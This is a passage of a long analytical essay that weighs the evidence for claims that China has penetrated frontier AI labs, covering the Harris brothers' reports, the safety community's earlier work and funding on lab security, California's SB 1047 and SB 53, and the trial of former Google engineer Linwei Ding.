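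The joke is evidence only of what people suspected. The claim about weights would settle much of the argument if true, but the Harris brothers don't say how these insiders knew, which models they meant or which states were responsible. In a footnote, they write that later events justified the insiders' concerns. Their examples include phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese spying, but none involved a state stealing a leading model's weights.

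The Harris brothers' public claims also became more definite. The February 2024 summary described theft as a risk. That June, Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that American work was "just being stolen on a routine basis". By April 2025, he and his brother considered it almost certain that China had penetrated every frontier lab. They gave the public no confirmed case that would explain the change, though they may have learned things they could not disclose.

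Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and in 2023 it had told members of Congress that it was reconsidering what to publish because of how China might use it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. David Bader, an outside academic at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said of the action plan that he saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats, in an interview with Krietzberg (2024), *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*.

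### The 2025 investigation

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris spent a year asking how the United States could build and protect superintelligence. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, people who had run cyber operations for governments, and researchers and executives at top labs. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel.

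Much of their findings concerns equipment. American data centres depend on China for many transformers, generators and power supplies, and some components have no other supplier. The brothers warn that China could hide back doors in these parts or delay replacements during a crisis. One former intelligence official told them the only sure defence was to control every component from the mine to installation.

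They were especially worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when the main machine is off. Whoever controls one has privileged access to the server. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70 per cent of them. The brothers say people should expect China to have targeted ASPEED already. That is a reasonable guess, since the company is an attractive target, but they do not report finding any tampering.

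The Harris brothers state as known fact that someone has installed back-door electronics in Chinese-made transformers, and they link to a news story as support. Reports of hidden devices in Chinese equipment are hard to judge without technical details. When Reuters published anonymous claims about communication devices in Chinese power inverters, the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for details and credible named sources. He was writing about another investigation, but the same standard is fair here.

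Their most convincing finding about data centres concerns sabotage. A former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion site. The site's security lead, who had little reason to exaggerate his employer's weakness, thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. However, the insecurity claim is about whether the labs can keep their secrets, and sabotaging a data centre would not give China any of them. It could only help indirectly, because a lab that lost its safest site might have to move its work somewhere its secrets were easier to steal.

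The evidence of theft itself is thinner. The brothers watched a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the machine running it. The demonstration proved that the technique is possible, but it did not extract weights from a frontier model. The brothers also told TIME's Billy Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that they had learned of one attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, but they did not name the company or the thief. A former senior intelligence official told them that China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. Google could confirm or deny this if it knew which research he meant.

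Their most specific account of a lab came from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two security holes. One gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. He thought the other would have let any employee copy weights out of the company's servers unnoticed. Testers had found the second hole and recorded it in OpenAI's internal documents and chat channels. He said security staff and managers knew about both holes and left them open for months, and he didn't know whether they had since been fixed. OpenAI told Perrigo that it was not clear what these claims referred to, but that they appeared outdated.

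That answer does not deny that the security holes existed. If the researcher is right, written records of at least one of them should exist, so an outside auditor could check his story. Even confirming a hole would not prove that a spy used it. The Harris brothers argue that China probably knew about the holes because the brothers had heard of them. But they heard from a man who chose to speak to them, and China may have had no such source.

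They describe a lab culture that puts speed first and resists all but token security. They partly blame transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and other ideologies, but quote nobody to support this. Their own experience is better evidence. As early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, friends in the industry were giving them updates about models still in training. This suggests that a patient foreign agent could have learned the same things through social contacts.

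### Anonymous sources

The Harris brothers had good reasons to keep their sources anonymous. One former researcher told them that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government, and people who have carried out secret operations can rarely speak under their own names. But without names, readers can't tell how many sources there are. The former OpenAI researcher who described the security holes could be the same man who said that the company's leaders did not care about security.

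The brothers cite "dozens of sources" for the poor state of lab security, but they published no list of interviews and did not say how many of them had worked at each lab, or when. Gladstone found many of its contacts through a network it had built over four years. People who were worried about security had more reason to talk to such a firm than people who thought their employer was doing well. The interviews can show that particular weaknesses existed, but not how common they were or which lab was worst.

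The public version of the 2025 report redacts the details of several attacks, and even the length of the gaps is random. Some secrecy is justified because publishing instructions for disabling a data centre would be reckless, but readers get the alarming conclusion without the information they would need to test it. The brothers say an unredacted version circulated in the White House, where officials with access to classified intelligence could have checked more of it.

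Gladstone also makes money by advising the government on the dangers it describes, so it has a financial interest in raising alarm. That is a reason to look for confirmation, not to assume that the brothers invented anything. They acknowledged that security at the labs had improved somewhat, and they printed a source's disagreement with their explanation for its weakness. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed with them about the balance of power. He told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia and obtained its intellectual property, and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable than those gangs. His argument relies on a public incident rather than a secret witness, but it too is only about what China could do.

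In May 2025, an executive at Strider Technologies, which sells intelligence to companies and governments, claimed there was "a massive uptick" in Chinese government recruitment of AI scientists in the United States (Erwin, 2025, *New report details China's push to dominate artificial intelligence*). Recruitment can be a way to obtain secrets, but it can also be ordinary hiring.

The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every lab depends on this sort of judgement. A former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence told the Harris brothers he believed it. The brothers reason that American methods would be easy to steal, and conclude that people should assume China already has all of them. That might be a sensible assumption for someone designing defences, but it offers little evidence of what China has done beyond the argument that China could steal the methods.

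### What the interviews reveal about attitudes to China

The 2025 report offers very little support for the claim about motive. Harris and Harris call some lab researchers naive for hiring through friends and social networks without thinking about national security. They quote no researcher who opposed stronger protection for fear of spoiling a deal with Beijing.

Several of the sources wanted more security than their employers did. Before Aschenbrenner published his essays, one researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and urged him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research.

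When the brothers discuss cooperation with China directly, they report the views of national security professionals, none of whom took the idea seriously. They do not say what the AI safety researchers among their contacts thought of it. The brothers themselves reject any agreement that depends on trusting Beijing, but they want the United States to develop chips that could verify whether a country was keeping its promises, which they hope could eventually make diplomacy possible.

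## What the safety community wrote, funded and lobbied for

Andreessen and Aschenbrenner made their accusations between March and June 2024, so the best test of the neglect claim is what members of the safety community wrote and paid for before then.

### Forum posts from 2019 to 2022

Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser predicted in June 2019 that states would try to steal AI secrets. They worked for Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the main philanthropic funder of AI safety. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about global catastrophic risks, they expected well-funded and increasingly sophisticated attacks on leading AI projects. They feared that theft would put advanced AI in the hands of someone malicious or careless, and thought it would intensify a race and leave too little time for safety research. As far as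 they knew, their view was already common among people who had studied AI strategy for several years. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument five years later.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy was aware of the danger but treated it as a hiring problem. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not name China, and they were mainly trying to recruit. Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the groups it funded, and sixteen months later it still had not found one. It knew too little about the field to judge candidates easily, and good ones could earn six or seven figures at a large technology company. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that organisations working on catastrophic risks needed between 3 and 15 such people, mostly for AI, and thought demand would probably pass 25 within ten years.

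Another writer on the forum, supported by a Stanford fellowship on existential risk, studied the spies inside the Manhattan Project. The writer concluded that people who cared about AI safety might have reason to oppose espionage even if they favoured no particular lab, because theft tends to shrink the leader's lead and make rivals more hostile. The writer also warned against countermeasures that would drive scientists out of conscientious projects.

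The fullest early treatment came in May 2022 from Jeffrey Ladish, who was on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim of the research group GovAI. They named China, citing its theft of American drone designs, and thought it might plausibly want to steal a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 for propaganda. They gave three reasons for states to target AI labs: military uses, commercial value, and a belief that AGI would be strategically decisive. They pointed out that militaries and intelligence agencies could read the same arguments that had persuaded effective altruists to take AI seriously.

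Ladish and Heim thought a lab was unusually hard to defend because it had so many parts. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each of whom presumably had a laptop and some access to the models, and the core of the Linux operating system alone contains over 20 million lines of code. An attacker could also go through a lab's suppliers, or trick a help desk into resetting a password. They expected spies to take an interest in AI governance researchers who seemed to know about systems in development, too.

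Their proposals were much less developed than their account of the threat. They recommended up-to-date devices, encryption, strong login checks, staff training and background checks as a first step. They asked people working on AI safety to invest in security immediately, since it is hard to add later, but they set no standard for labs to meet and proposed no law.

Several readers doubted that any of this would stop a state. One argued that a company would need another state's help, and that good security would slow careful developers while careless ones went ahead. A reader on LessWrong, a related forum, agreed that keeping out state hackers was extremely hard but didn't think it mattered much, because very little important research spread through espionage. That was a reasonable view in early 2022, when by Aschenbrenner's own account the labs had published nearly everything. Ladish, however,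 told another commenter, who had asked which secrets were worth keeping, that many labs were being irresponsible about what they published.

One exchange bears directly on the motive claim. A commenter saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least a lab's source code, and so suspected that treaties or mutual deterrence would be necessary. The commenter wanted a deal because security looked hopeless, rather than dismissing security because they wanted a deal, and still called the subject important, neglected and worth more work. Ladish replied that nobody yet knew whether a lab could be made secure enough, and that many AI safety plans would fail if it couldn't.

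A different forum discussion offers the critics better support. Someone who had raised security with several organisations reported hearing only three answers: that their security was unacceptably weak, that they probably hadn't attracted anyone's attention yet, or that they were trying to hire somebody and finding it really hard. The commenter admitted that this was an impression from a limited number of conversations, and named none of the organisations. But the second answer shows the kind of complacency the critics describe, and it has nothing to do with hopes for Beijing.

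### Ladish's warning in February 2024

By early 2024 Ladish had left Anthropic and was running Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, Ladish (2024) made most of the case that Aschenbrenner would make four months later. The written version came out about five months after the talk, so most people outside the conference could read it only after Aschenbrenner's essay had appeared.

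Ladish's "informed guess" was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, well short of the security needed to stop a leading state. He expected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets, though he described no incident. He thought the models of the time were too weak for such a theft to be catastrophic, but that this would change within a few years.

He cited RAND's suggestion that the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, but said he didn't know enough to judge it. He himself estimated the cost at about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, and warned that this figure was not well calibrated.

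If the estimate is roughly right, the cost is high. A company that spends a third of its money on security has two-thirds left, so a rival with the same budget can spend 1.5 times as much on everything else. At the rate Aschenbrenner gives for progress in training methods, it takes about four months to make up a factor of 1.5. That is far less than the two-year lead he wanted to protect, but more than half of the seven-month lead Mahmood thought American models had in 2026. The calculation crudely assumes that money converts directly into computing power, but it shows why Ladish didn't expect companies to pay voluntarily, though he thought commercial incentives might get a lab to SL3 and perhaps SL4.

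He therefore wanted the government involved. Intelligence agencies have the best attackers, so only they could test whether a lab would withstand an attack by a state, and they can vet staff in ways that employment law forbids companies to use. But most of the best defenders work for technology companies. He favoured some kind of partnership, though he admitted that he had no clear plan for one. He also had a concern unrelated to China, which was that a government might gain sole control of such a powerful technology.

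The talk contains the most damaging admission about the community's record, which is that Anthropic's security team in 2022 consisted of two part-timers, Ladish and his colleague Ben Mann. People worried about catastrophic risk had founded the company, and one of the two was warning everyone who would listen that states would try to steal its work. Ladish remembered thinking that they were "so not on track for this". He could think of only a few more people working on the problem elsewhere.

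By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen people under a security chief hired from Google, and Anthropic planned to double it soon. The growth began before Andreessen or Aschenbrenner had said anything in public, so their criticism cannot have prompted it. The growth also suggests that the earlier weakness was partly a matter of priorities, since a company that found dozens of security staff in two years could probably have started with more than two part-timers, even though good people were scarce.

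Ladish asked his audience to raise their hands if they had heard of AI safety levels, which tie a model's abilities to the precautions it needs, and nearly everyone had. Significantly fewer had heard of security levels. The comparison is a little unfair because RAND had introduced security levels only a few months earlier, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on security.

### Who paid for the research

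At the end of 2023 journalists were making almost the opposite complaint, that effective altruists had too much influence over AI security. VentureBeat (2023) reported that RAND's interim report on protecting model weights had five authors, all with strong connections to the movement. The lead author, Sella Nevo, ran the RAND centre that produced the report. Donors including Open Philanthropy had paid for both the centre and the report. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, ran a security book club for people in the movement. In August 2023 he had also spoken at a forum on security and existential risk that was funded with effective altruist money.

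The final report, published in 2024, credits only "gifts from RAND supporters". RAND thanks Heim, Ladish's co-author from 2022, and Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, among the people who helped with editing, reviewing or strategic thinking. In a later report from the same centre, RAND names Open Philanthropy as a donor and says that donors have no influence over findings. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, lists RAND's threat modelling for weight security among the work it had supported in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). So some of the money and people behind the scale now used to describe how insecure the labs are came from the community accused of ignoring the problem.

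It is much harder to work out how high a priority lab security was. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and similar records show that the funder gave RAND large sums for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. Other figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and from *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, on the website of Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner.

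| Recipient of Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving money | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| RAND, October 2023 | $10.5 million | Several projects, including policy training, RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China |
| RAND, August 2024 | $6 million | Its Technology and Security Policy Center |
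| Safe AI Forum, two grants | $1.2 million | AI policy |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | More than $70 million over two years | Technical safety research |
| Resolution, 2026 | $160 million | Alignment research, meaning work on making AI do what people intend |

None of the three gifts to RAND was earmarked for protecting model weights, and only an unknown share of the money can have gone to that work. The funder's annual totals do not show how much went to security either, because they combine it with technical safety and the training of new people. Those totals were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. One grant that was plainly for security was much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp*, a copy of the grant record, lists $223,134 for a course on securing advanced AI systems. Labs also pay for their own security, as they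 should, so a philanthropist has less reason to fund it than to fund research no company would buy.

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, so it is the closest entry in the table to spending on engagement. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026. These sums are small, and if spending reflects priorities, alignment research competed with security for the community's attention far more than talks with Chinese scientists did. The October 2023 gift also helped RAND set up a centre for studying China, which suggests that the funder was not trying to ignore the country.

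### Careers and headcounts

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours, the community's main source of career advice, began to rank information security among the best careers a person could choose. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) warned that hackers might steal the details of a very powerful AI model, putting careful developers' work in the hands of reckless people. Staff at AI labs had told 80,000 Hours that security jobs were important and hard to fill. The article named no foreign state as a likely thief, and its main example was the 2016 hacking of a US presidential campaign. The promotion to top priority came almost four years after Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed the career with 80,000 Hours in 2019.

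80,000 Hours called information security "extremely important, neglected, and tractable". Effective altruists choose causes by these criteria, and a neglected problem is one where an extra person or dollar should achieve more. Calling a field neglected is therefore a way of recruiting for it. Critics who quote such passages as confessions would find better evidence in the number of people working in the field.

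Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving estimated in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that about 120 people had done significant work on five problems in securing AI, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. Only one of the five was preventing the theft of weights and methods, and it had some 30 to 40 contributors. The others included controlling what AI systems can do inside a company and checking how other people use their computing power. She counted 150 to 200 people working on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, which she considered relatively well resourced.

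Chaver called her investigation shallow and said she had probably missed private work. She counted people who advance the field with existential risk in mind, so her total presumably excludes most of the staff who guard a lab from day to day. Even so, a few dozen people is not many for a problem that Ladish had described as needing all hands on deck. Chaver was writing after the funder changed its name in late 2025, more than six years after Zabel and Muehlhauser's post.

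Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, by Coefficient Giving's staff, listed projects that nobody was running, including software to detect and block attempts to copy model weights. It said such gaps persisted mainly because funders received no promising applications. *We need non cybersecurity people too*, by an adviser to effective altruists on technical careers, reported that so many people now wanted to retrain in cybersecurity that there might soon be too many. But these were beginners, and the shortage Chaver described was of mid-career engineers with experience at large cloud companies, frontier labs or national security agencies. Such engineers take a decade to train, which is one reason a late start is hard to make up for.

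The community also started with the easier part of the problem, protecting model weights. RAND's 2024 report excluded unpublished methods, partly because many more people need to know a model's design than need to copy its weights. That was a sensible limit for a first study, but it left the secrets Aschenbrenner considered most urgent in June 2024 without a comparable framework until Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published one in July 2026. This gap is the best-supported part of the critics' charge of neglect.

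### California's bills

Safety groups also tried to make protecting model weights a legal duty. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists both the theft of a model's weights and a model acting without being asked to as safety incidents.

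The drafters had more than ordinary criminals in mind. A version reproduced by LegiPlex defines an "advanced persistent threat" as an adversary with great expertise and resources who combines cyber, physical and deceptive methods to get into an organisation and stay there. Security specialists use the term mainly for hackers who work for states.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, opposed SB 1047. So did technology industry groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. a16z was fighting a cybersecurity mandate a few months after its co-founder had declared that China was downloading the labs' work every night. But the bill also required, among other things, safety testing and the ability to shut a model down, and a16z could object to those duties without wanting weaker security.

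For the same reason, support for the bill is only modest evidence of concern about spies. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* mentions cybersecurity as one of several basic precautions, alongside attempts to find a model's flaws and safeguards against its misuse. The bill would have required reasonable protection, but not SL5. Support for it does show that safety advocates put political effort into a binding rule that would have made labs guard their weights, and that they started before Aschenbrenner urged them to.

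Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, required less. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. Each company still chooses how strong that security should be. Arnold's complaint that disclosure cannot stop a spy applies to much of this law, although a lab now risks a penalty if it publicly promises good security and doesn't provide it.

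### How the community's position answers the charge

Only some of the people accused of neglecting lab security can fairly reply that they raised it first. Nevo came close to making this reply in December 2023, when VentureBeat asked him about his ties to effective altruism. He said that until recently the movement had been one of the main groups discussing, working on and advocating AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the area had probably come across it. He was answering a charge of undue influence, before anyone had made the charge about espionage. The dates support the reply for Zabel, Muehlhauser, Ladish, Heim and RAND. They give weaker support to a lab that employed two part-time security staff, or to safety researchers who never worked on security.

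Government officials acted on lab security in 2023, some years after the first forum posts but before the critics, which matters for judging how unusual the community's record was. By Nevo's account, companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on protecting weights months before RAND's interim report appeared. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then required developers of the most powerful models to report what they were doing to protect them. Nevo said that neither he nor his centre had worked on the order or known about it.

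Much of the community agrees with the critics about the labs' security. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, set up a task force on how American labs could reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from the labs, and says that current best practice falls short of that level. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. In *Security*, a talk published by the safety group FAR.AI, one of the task force's leaders said that frontier labs were not protected against a state that made them a priority. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a proposed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. All this came after Aschenbrenner's essay, but it makes it hard to argue that people worried about AI safety want the labs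 left vulnerable.

A few members of the community have reservations about security itself. Chaver mentions that it could concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike, and a commenter on Ladish and Heim's post suggested that a spy's report might calm a rival who wrongly feared being overtaken. Chaver was still recruiting people to protect the labs, and the commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm.

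## What the court cases proved

Criminal trials are better evidence of theft than posts and grant records, which can show only when the safety community began to worry about it. At trial, prosecutors must produce documents and witnesses that a defence lawyer can challenge. The fullest public record of a theft from a leading AI company comes from *United States v. Linwei Ding*. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found that Ding, a former Google engineer, had stolen the company's AI secrets and had meant or known that this would benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge upheld the finding of theft but threw out the finding about benefit to the Chinese government.

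### A thousand files through a notes application

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. He helped make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most companies use for AI, work efficiently there. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the whole system's hardware and software.

Ding copied Google's files from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to his personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said that using Apple Notes helped him evade immediate detection. Aschenbrenner cited the case in 2024 to show how little skill such a theft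 took.

Accounts of how much Ding took differ, and neither indictment gives a number of pages. In the first, the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors alleged that he took more than 500 files, and they raised that to more than 1,000 the next year. A press release after the verdict, the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. But Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's count as 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The 14,000 pages are probably everything he copied, and the 2,000 only those containing trade secrets. The trial concerned 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

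Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs for itself: the chip's internal specifications, the machines that contain it and the software that lets thousands of TPUs share a job. Two covered Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software.

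None of the seven categories included model weights. The documents explained how to build and run an AI supercomputer, which is different from knowing how to train a better model on one. But Molly Priedeman, one of the prosecutors, said expert witnesses had testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build. He would still have needed a manufacturer for any chips he copied.

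### Two start-ups in China

About three weeks after the copying began, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that wanted to speed up AI work on GPUs. The chief executive had offered him the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and, while still employed by Google, joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu.

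By the end of May 2023 he had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He entered the company in MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, and gave a MiraclePlus affiliate a 7 per cent stake in return for investment. On 24 November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Five days later he sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

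Ding did not tell Google about either company. Priedeman argued that Ding copied files as his business needed them, because he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, replied that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The charges did not require proof that he had. Ding could have shared the files during the months he spent in China while they were in his personal account, but the convictions don't establish that anyone there received them.

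### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, after he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the non-public information he held, but did not mention the thousand files in his first account.

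Google left Ding's network access in place for another three weeks. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. He downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found his uploads from 2022 and 2023. Its investigators also watched camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on three days when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this to make it look as though he was at work. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

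Google's own detection caught only the small upload in December. Google found the main theft just over 19 months after the first upload, because someone learned of the pitch in Beijing and gave investigators a reason to search the records. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, which is true only of the December upload.

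Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and limits on network access for staff travelling to China. It also had an automatic alert for an employee who badged into a building while logging in from somewhere else. Prosecutors listed these measures because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The defence said Google had not done so. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, some documents carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. Fondo told the jury that nobody at Google seemed to understand its system for labelling confidential files.

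The jury sided with the prosecutors, but a company can take reasonable steps and still lose a thousand files to one engineer. If the defence's figure is right, a foreign intelligence service that wanted many of these documents could have approached any of 160,000 people. On RAND's scale, a system at SL3 should stop an insider with real access, so Google's protection of these documents fell short of that standard in 2022 and 2023. But RAND designed the scale for model weights, which far fewer people need to access. The case is therefore much better evidence of how Google guarded its engineering documents than of how it guarded its models.

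### One theft, two crimes

In March 2024 prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets. A second indictment, in February 2025, raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets. The theft and espionage charges covered the same copying, the same documents and almost all the same dates, but differed in whom Ding allegedly meant to benefit.

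For theft under section 1832, prosecutors had to prove that he intended the secrets to economically benefit anyone other than Google, himself included, and that he intended or knew that this would injure Google. For economic espionage under section 1831, they had to prove that he intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, its instrumentality or its agent, whether economically or in some other way. An instrumentality is, roughly, a body that the government controls, such as a state-owned company. Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each espionage count up to 15 years and $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

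Before the trial, Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria refused. He ruled that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that a benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). On this reading, the crime is broader than the word "espionage" suggests, because someone who has never met a foreign official can commit it.

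Even so, Chhabria doubted much of the government's theory. He accepted that an internal Zhisuan memo was enough to take the charge to trial, because it discussed selling the company's services to public universities and local governments. He was less persuaded that Ding wanted to advance Beijing's plans for AI, and found it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than use an opportunity it was providing to benefit himself. Prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended or knew of a benefit to the government, and a benefit to China as a country would not be enough. Arguments like Mahmood's omit this distinction, because they treat Chinese employees as extensions of the state on the grounds that the law obliges them to help it.

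At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria also said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, as reported in Law360's *USA v. Ding*, but he let the charges go ahead. After the trial, he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

The trial lasted 11 days. On 29 January 2026, after a total of three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". FDD, a national security think tank, used almost the same words in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). Both statements went further than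 the verdict, because under Chhabria's reading of the statute the jury had to decide only whether Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, not whether he was acting for anyone but himself.

### Why the espionage verdicts fell

All 14 counts covered copying that ended in April 2023. Most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from several months later.

| Date | What Ding did |
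|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Copied Google's files to his personal cloud account |
| June 2022 to 17 April 2023 | Committed the thefts charged in the indictment |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founded Zhisuan |
| September and October 2023 | Took steps that prosecutors used to show he wanted to work with state-controlled bodies |
| 17 November 2023 | Circulated a presentation that cited China's national AI policies |
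| December 2023 | Prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and downloaded the stolen files to his own computer |

The talent programme was the most direct link to the state. Such programmes offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge to China from abroad. In his application Ding wrote that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The Zhisuan memo about government customers also dates from December 2023. Prosecutors said the evidence showed he meant to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom AI chips.

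A thief commits economic espionage only if he has the required intent or knowledge at the time of the theft. If someone copies files in April to enrich himself and decides in September to look for government customers, the April copying is theft but not economic espionage. At a hearing in mid-2026, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to conclude from what Ding did in September or October that he had the necessary intent in April, and called the government's position "a real stretch".

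Prosecutor Casey Boome answered that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the whole plan, including the partnership with state bodies, as early as May 2022. Priedeman, also for the prosecution, argued that the December 2023 downloads were part of the same continuing crime because they involved the same secrets and the same goal. That would mean the evidence from the autumn came before the crime ended. Chhabria replied that Ding had completed the theft by April, and that the government had never told the jury he committed another theft in December.

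The judge issued his written rulings in two parts. On 29 June he refused to overturn the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets. That finding supported the theft convictions, but it also explained the copying without any role for the Chinese government.

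On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent as much as timing can. A clumsy theft is easier to explain as one man's opportunism than as part of a plan to help a state.

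Chhabria concluded that no reasonable jury could have found, on the evidence it heard, that Ding knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Showing that he knew this would have been enough, and prosecutors did not have to show that he was working for China. Some reports therefore understate how much the government failed to prove. The Next Web, for example, wrote that prosecutors had never shown Ding was working for China.

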